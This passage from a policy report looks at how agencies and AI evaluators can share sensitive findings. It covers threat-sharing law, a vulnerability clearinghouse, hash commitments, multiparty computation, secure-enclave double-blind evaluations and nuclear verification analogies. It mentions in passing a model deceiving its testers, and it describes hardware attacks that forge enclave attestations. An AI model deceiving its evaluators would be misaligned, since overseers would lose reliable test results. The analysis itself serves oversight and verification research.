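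The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single participant. A private security platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the entries in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The full total probably counts many indicators twice, once in each collection.

Volume is a poor measure of usefulness. The Commerce Department said many indicators lacked the context to show whether they were still relevant. A Treasury security team reported getting information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. DHS inspectors contacted 135 participants, and the companies that replied found the service useful. But only 10 participants replied, and none of them was a federal agency.

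Congress has let the act's protections lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). In early December 2026, the act was in force only until 11 December unless Congress extended it again.

The main obstacle is a dispute over online speech, not secrecy. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not accept a long renewal unless it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to bypass the dispute by using the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

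So far the lapses seem to have done limited damage. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That would be a bigger problem for AI, where most sharing has yet to begin.

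The act also fits AI imperfectly, because Congress wrote it before generative AI and it does not mention the technology. A report that a model had exploited a flaw in a router would probably count as threat information, but a report that it had deceived its testers or given useful advice about a pathogen probably would not. Daniel thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but wanted Congress to add newer threats to them, such as distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers.

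### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026 as Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Defense Department and CISA. Companies and agencies report flaws, many of them found by AI models. Engineers from industry and government check that each flaw is real, decide which are most urgent and work on repairs. The clearinghouse also coordinates searches so that teams do not duplicate each other's scans. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports.

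A software patch is an unusually good way to share a finding, because users can install it without learning how anyone found the flaw. But the flaw doesn't stay hidden for long, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. This leaves users who are slow to install the patch worse off than before.

Distributing vulnerabilities safely is harder than collecting them. When the Gold Eagle clearinghouse opened, officials were still building a way to share them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The law firm McDonald Hopkins noted in *Gold Eagle Initiative* that the public could not use the clearinghouse and that it was unclear how it worked.

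The order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires the Treasury to consult the NSA's director when it sets up the clearinghouse. But it sets no deadline for telling a software maker about a flaw, and it neither allows nor forbids the NSA to exploit a flaw before the maker repairs it. A company might hesitate to report a flaw in its own product without knowing whether the NSA may exploit it first.

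Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 act. A senior official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The clearinghouse could keep working during a lapse, but companies that shared details of their weaknesses would have less protection from lawsuits and disclosure.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Protection | Usefulness | Speed | Who can override a refusal |
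|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear line | Strong if the author is careful | Good for warnings, poor for checking evidence | Hours to weeks | The agency's superiors, or a panel on appeal |
| Classified annex | Strong | Good for Congress, weaker for the public | Often months | Congress, in principle |
| Cleared staff | Fairly strong | Good if the reader can act alone | Fast, once they have clearances | Nobody below the agency's superiors |
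| Managed access | Depends on the host's preparation | Good for narrow questions | Days | Nobody can force entry, but inspectors report the refusal |
| Blurring or delay | Lasts until someone reverses it or time runs out | Moderate | Immediate for blurring, months for delay | The president, or a fixed deadline |
| Neutral collector | Strong for the reporter's identity | Good for finding hazards, poor for counting them | Days for urgent hazards | Nobody, since reporting is voluntary |
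| Automated indicators | Strong for sources | Uneven, because context is missing | Seconds after release | Nobody, since sharing is voluntary |

The fastest methods carry the least context. An indicator can reach a thousand firewalls in seconds because it contains very little information, while the allied institutes in the invented example need logs that someone must edit by hand. An urgent warning and a full evaluation should therefore go out separately, so that editing the evaluation does not delay the warning.

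These methods make it safer for an agency to release a finding, but the last column shows that most of them do little when an agency prefers not to. For instance, the Senate's rules let it vote to publish classified information over the president's objection, but it has never done so.

### If the agency still chooses

Critics can fairly object that a security agency writes the tear line, picks the deletions and decides whom to clear. Inspectors general offer some outside scrutiny, but they may not check whether the information needs to be secret. The DHS inspectors examined 30 classified items from 2023 and concluded that CISA had classified them correctly. But CISA had copied the markings from the original documents, as the rules require, so the inspectors confirmed only that it had copied them accurately.

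American rules let people who already hold classified information go further and challenge its classification. If the agency rejects the challenge or doesn't answer within 120 days, they can appeal to the interagency panel that also hears appeals from the public. A CAISSI analyst could use this route without leaking anything. But AI moves quickly enough that rivals might be able to reproduce a finding before the appeal begins.

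Independent review has worked better when the reviewers had power over the agencies. In 1992, Congress ordered the release of records on the assassination of President Kennedy and created a board of five private citizens with security clearances to oversee it. To withhold a record, an agency had to provide clear and convincing evidence of harm, and only the president could overrule the board. By 1998 the board had voted on more than 27,000 documents that agencies had previously released only in part. The agencies agreed to release about 33,000 more without a vote, which suggests that the prospect of losing changed their behaviour. But most of the records were about 30 years old, so the case does not show that such a board could judge a recent test of an AI model.

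The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a newer body with less power, reviewed an active NSA surveillance programme in 2013 and 2014. It could not order the release of classified facts, but it persuaded the government to declassify more than 100 of them for its public report. The board was also easy to disable. It lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

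Under automatic declassification, nobody has to argue for the release of each record. Since the 1990s, American rules have required agencies to open historically valuable records after 25 years unless an exemption applies, and agencies have declassified more than a billion pages under this and related programmes. The process is not fully automatic, because agencies first review many of the records for exemptions.

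Twenty-five years is far too long for AI, but the method could work with shorter terms. Each deletion in the invented finding stops being necessary after a particular event, such as the release of a repair or of the model. A rule could require the agency to name that event when it makes the deletion and to publish the detail once the event happens, unless someone outside the agency agrees to an extension. The foreign ministry's network might stay secret for decades, but the agency would publish the gateway's name by the end of June.

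## Can cryptography and secure hardware prove a result without exposing the data?

Tear lines, cleared staff and neutral collectors all depend on someone who is allowed to see the secret before others get the safe version. Cryptography and secure hardware can sometimes replace that person with a mathematical procedure or a machine that handles the secret and releases only an agreed answer. If this worked perfectly, inspectors would learn only whether the host had cheated, which would remove the trade-off between transparency and security that stops rival states from accepting inspections.

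### Sealing a result now and opening it later

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same one. An evaluator can therefore publish a test's fingerprint today and the test itself next year, and anyone can check that the two match. Cryptographers call the published fingerprint a hash commitment.

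A hash alone does not hide a secret that has few possible values. The invented hacking test described earlier had a pass mark of 20 out of 40. If the agency published the hash of the number 20, an adversary could hash every number from 0 to 40 and see which one matched. The agency should instead hash the pass mark together with a long random number, and reveal both later. If the random number has 128 bits, the adversary would have about 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities to try for each pass mark.

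An evaluator can also commit to a whole set of questions and reveal them one at a time. It hashes each question with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. For 1,000 questions this takes ten rounds. To prove later that a question belonged to the set, the evaluator reveals that question, its random number and ten of the intermediate hashes. Outsiders could pick 20 questions at random and judge their quality while the other 980 stayed secret.

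In AI testing, commitments would help most with suspicions about timing. When the NSA set the classified threshold for covered frontier models, it could publish a commitment to it that day. If it later declassified the threshold, outsiders could confirm that officials had not changed it to catch or spare a particular company. The NSA would have to be limited to one commitment, since an agency with several could open whichever was convenient. A commitment to a finding would likewise show what the agency knew and when, which an agency that fears blame may dislike. The agency could still refuse to open a commitment, and opening it would not prove that the result was correct.

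### Adding up private numbers

Multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In the classic example, retold in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances.

Suppose states A, B and C had 12, 7 and 23 AI incidents last year and want to learn only the total. They agree to keep just the remainder after dividing by 1,000, so 1,012 counts as 12. Each state splits its count into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 999 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count. It keeps one share and privately sends one to each of the other states.

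| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count (12) | 412 | 305 | 295 |
| B's count (7) | 158 | 660 | 189 |
| C's count (23) | 731 | 84 | 208 |
| Sum of the shares held | 301 | 49 | 692 |

Each state adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The three sums come to 1,042, so the total is 42. B has seen only 305, a random number that is one share of A's count. Even two shares of a count reveal nothing without the third, because every possible count is equally consistent with them.

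The total itself reveals more. A can subtract its own 12 and learn that B and C had 30 incidents between them. If A and B collude, they can subtract 12 and 7 from 42 and learn that C had 23. Better cryptography can't prevent this, since anyone who knows the exact total and all the other counts can do the subtraction. Repeated totals are risky even without collusion. If a fourth state joins and the total for the same year rises to 51, everyone knows the newcomer had nine.

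The states can protect themselves by adding small random errors, called noise, to their counts before they split them. The usual standard for this protection is differential privacy. To hide whether any single incident is in the data, each state draws its error from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with a scale of 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more protection. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2, and adding or removing one incident changes the probability of any published total by a factor of at most e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65.

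Suppose the errors, rounded to whole numbers, are +2 for A, −1 for B and +3 for C. The published total is then 46. A and B can remove their own counts and errors but not C's error, so they get 26 for C instead of 23. If A had supplied all the noise, it could have removed all of it.

This much noise hides one incident but not C's approximate count, because an error with a scale of 2 is at most 6 about 95% of the time. Hiding a whole count of up to 25 requires a scale of 25/0.5, or 50. If all three states added that much noise, their combined error would usually be larger than the total.

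Larger groups can get a more accurate total by jointly generating one error inside the computation, so that no member knows it. An error with a scale of 50 has an average size of 50, which is about 36% of the total for ten states with 14 incidents each, but under 4% for 100 such states. The international AI network has only ten members, so it could hide single incidents with little loss of accuracy, but hiding a member's whole count would make the total too inaccurate to use. Members would also have to limit how often they published, because fresh errors on the same figure average out.

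The method also doesn't stop C from entering 2 instead of 23, and it makes a false count harder to notice because nobody sees the separate figures. It therefore works best when the members have little reason to lie, for instance because they all want to know whether a rare kind of failure is becoming common. Danish farmers used multiparty computation in 2008 to trade rights to grow sugar beet without revealing their bids to the company that bought their crop. No AI institute appears to have published a trial of it with incident counts.

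### Running a secret test on a secret model

Multiparty computation is quick for sums but very slow for a large AI model, because the computers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. Evaluators have instead tried secure enclaves, in which a chip keeps a program and its data hidden from the owner of the computer.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in the computer's memory with it. The chip also hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a second key, derived from its secret numbers, to produce a record called an attestation. Because the manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, a remote user can check that the attestation came from a genuine chip and that the enclave is running the agreed software.

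For an AI test, the company and the evaluator both check the attestation before sending in the model's weights and the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed output and shuts down. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a version in which the enclave ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. A second attestation can later show a customer that an answer came from the tested model. Without this step, a company could submit a safe model for testing and sell a different one.

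Each side may also have code it doesn't want to show. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, lets a company or an evaluator hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave.

OpenMined first tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. They used public stand-ins for the secrets, with the old model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

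The first test with real secrets followed in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that two outside bodies had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards that the industry consortium MLCommons had never given to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

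The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method rather than about Gemini. The report cites an Nvidia estimate that enclaves slow computing by less than 5%, and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Developing the software was more expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year grant of $10,943,400 from Open Philanthropy.

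The pilot also fell short of its design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open functions would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave's protection fails if the owner of the computers and the chip's manufacturer collude. In the pilot, AVERI's prompts were on computers owned by Google, which also owned the model and was not supposed to see the prompts.

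Physical control of the machine matters because of an attack called TEE.fail, made public in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech had extracted secret keys, including those that sign attestations, by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The attack works against Intel's TDX, the processor protection that the Gemini pilot used, and an attacker with the stolen keys could make an unprotected Nvidia chip appear protected. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem.

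There is no sign that Google did anything like this, and doing so would have risked its cloud business for a few test prompts. A government that hosted a rival's unreleased model would have much more to gain. A guard from each side might deter tampering, but the parties would then be relying on the guards as well as cryptography.

Larger models create more ways for data to leak. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100, the chip in both pilots, doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Encryption still leaves side channels, physical traces such as timing or power use that depend on the secret data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists electromagnetic signals and shared caches among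 the known side channels for Nvidia chips.

Even a perfectly secure enclave has to release a result, which can reveal secret information. A company that could submit unlimited models could work out a secret pass mark from which ones passed, and a tester who sees every answer can choose questions that reveal as much as possible about the model. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff read the model's answers. Releasing only a score would expose less, but it would make errors in the scoring program harder to detect.

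Enclaves would let the NSA run its classified hacking test on an unreleased model without showing the company the questions or taking a copy of the model. But if the company can't see its model's answers, only the NSA will know if the model finds a serious flaw. The parties could avoid this because PySyft lets them choose, before the test begins, who will receive the result. They could have the enclave send the company its score automatically, before any official knew whether the score was embarrassing.

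### Proving one fact about a model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben holds the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

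An AI company can similarly publish a commitment to a model's weights and supply, with each answer, a proof that the committed model produced it. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) explain in *ZKTorch* that a user can then trust the calculation without seeing the weights. An institute could use such proofs to check that a company was still selling the model the institute had tested. Unlike an enclave, this method doesn't require trusting a chipmaker.

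The difficulty is that a proof takes far more computing than the answer itself. Systems for making proofs are improving, and Chen and colleagues made theirs up to six times faster than a general-purpose one. *Toward Web 4.0*, a 2026 survey, reports that another system, zkLLM, can prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, for a text of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). At 15 minutes each, proving the answers to 1,500 questions of that length would take about 16 days. The survey also reports that a third system, zkPyTorch, takes 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, or nearly 21 hours for an answer of 500 tokens. The zkLLM and zkPyTorch figures come from different methods and set-ups, so they don't show which system is better, but both systems are far too slow for a busy chatbot.

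More processors don't always help. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system stopped getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads because the threads were waiting for data from memory. *NanoZK* (2026) breaks the proof into layers. One part of a layer took about six seconds to prove and 22 milliseconds to check, but another part needed more than 128 gigabytes of memory even with only 512 values representing each token. Models with seven or eight billion parameters typically use around 4,000 values per token.

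Checking a proof is much faster than making one. In tests on a model with seven billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper proposes a faster method, in which the company commits to all the model's internal calculations and then reveals a small part of them for inspection. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check takes about 12. However, the revealed part includes some of the weights, so the method gives up some secrecy.

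*Beyond Training* (2026), which rates AI governance methods by readiness, puts zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers in the category "Requires R&D". None of the four vendors it examined offered them. An institute could already use the proofs for occasional checks on small models. But a proof would confirm only that the calculation was correct, not that the test questions were good or that the model performed at its full ability.

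### What nuclear inspectors have tried

Arms control researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before it is dismantled, but the measurements that would prove it could also reveal the design. Treaties have mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead of verifying warheads.

One approach is an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only whether the object passed. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. It measures gamma rays to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, they started with cobalt-60 as a harmless substitute, then tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. *The United Kingdom-Norway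 Initiative* (2015), by the two countries, reports that they then improved the device's accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples, but still regarded it as a research tool.

A practice inspection in 2010 showed why a good device isn't enough. Norwegian inspectors visited a British site where their hosts, for security reasons, withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the weapon containers were made. The inspectors could not tell whether the hosts could fool a radiation detector there, so they never settled on how to use one.

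*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a Princeton method intended to avoid recording the secret at all. It works rather like laying a photograph over its negative. The host first exposes a set of gel detectors to neutrons, which leave bubbles in the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce. The inspectors then send neutrons through the object onto the same detectors. If the object is genuine, the two patterns cancel out and every detector should end up with about the same number of bubbles, while a fake leaves a visible pattern.

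A dishonest host could prepare detectors to match a fake. The inspectors therefore decide at random which detectors to use with the suspect objects and which with a reference warhead they trust, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile. Let *n* be the number of objects, including the reference, and β the chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. The host's chance of getting away with it is at most

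1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten objects and a β of 0.1, this comes to 19%, and repeating the test lowers it further.

The experiment used aluminium and steel blocks instead of a warhead, and seven detectors that should each have finished with about 1,191 bubbles. When the blocks matched the reference, the detectors differed no more than chance would produce. Three altered arrangements were clearly detected. A fourth, in which aluminium replaced one steel block, gave a result that chance would produce about once in 77 tests, so inspectors would have had to repeat the test.

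MIT researchers Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, sent a beam of high-energy photons through a test object and onto a foil, and measured only what came off the foil. In a real inspection, the host would keep the foil's exact make-up secret, so the inspectors could compare two objects without working out what was in either. When lead replaced all the uranium, the readings differed from those of the genuine object by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations. When it replaced half, they differed by 4.6. A genuine object measured on another day differed by 1.7, below the alarm level of 3.

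Each MIT measurement took about an hour, and the researchers estimated that a dedicated facility for real warheads would cost about $5 million. The method isn't fully zero-knowledge, because the inspectors see the scrambled readings and might be able to work backwards from them. The researchers suggest hiding extra plates of warhead material in the beam to prevent this.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest experiment, an electronic barrier built from about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and single transistors, with no software or digital chips. Only 15 of them carry the sensitive signal. The device counts neutrons in two agreed time windows and shows the totals on a row of lights. It distinguished enriched uranium from depleted uranium by six standard deviations, although that result uses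 only the two days when the neutron source was stable. The team has not yet tested it on plutonium or on a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape.

No state has yet used such a method to confirm under a treaty that another has dismantled a warhead. The experiments show that an inspector can learn one fact about a simple object without learning much else. To verify dismantlement, states would still need a treaty and a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

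### Trusting a machine that someone else built

The host will worry that a measuring device supplied by the inspectors secretly records the warhead's design, while the inspectors will worry that one supplied by the host always shows a pass. Each side also needs time alone with the device to check it, and could use that time to tamper with it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls the host's safety and security check a "prime opportunity" for tampering. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, inspectors mainly checked that their neutron detectors responded to a known source, and did little to look for altered software.

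One remedy is for the inspectors to bring several copies of the device. The host takes all but two apart, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that a malicious substitution escapes detection at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], where *n* is the number of copies, or 1 in 45 for ten copies. That figure applies if the substitution works only when both remaining copies are altered. If one altered copy is enough, the chance that it is among the remaining two is 2/*n*, or 1 in 5 for ten copies.

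Inspectors can check a circuit by taking it apart when it has 500 parts that fit under an X-ray machine. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and inspectors can't rule out that some of them do something extra. AI models need such chips, so evaluators can't go back to simple electronics. They have to trust the manufacturer, and the companies behind the enclaves in these pilots (Nvidia, Intel and AMD) are all American.

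Trask and colleagues point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the manufacturer's hidden software is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't use it to target one victim. That reassures a customer who fears the cloud company, but not a government that fears the manufacturer's government. The second fear is reasonable, because for decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to more than 100 governments. American agencies might accept a test in an American enclave, but Chinese ones would have good reason to refuse.

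American agencies have a newer reason for caution. In December 2026, outsiders suspected a weakness in P-256, the elliptic curve used in signatures that Intel's attestations have relied on. If the weakness exists and can be exploited in practice, anyone who knows how could forge an attestation without touching the machine. The NSA may know whether this is possible, but a civilian evaluator choosing an enclave does not.

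Britain and Norway dealt with mistrust by designing their device together, including the data it would collect and every part of its hardware and software. They wrote its program in two programming languages to see which would be easier to check. AI institutes can't design their own chips, but they could jointly choose the software, buy the computers and decide where to keep them. A partnership between NIST and OpenMined on private evaluation, which is meant to inform voluntary standards, could be a starting point. Allied institutes could practise on open-weight models, as the 2024 pilot did, because those weights are already public and a leak would do no harm. They would also learn whether security agencies were willing to let an agreed machine release a result that the agencies had not seen first.
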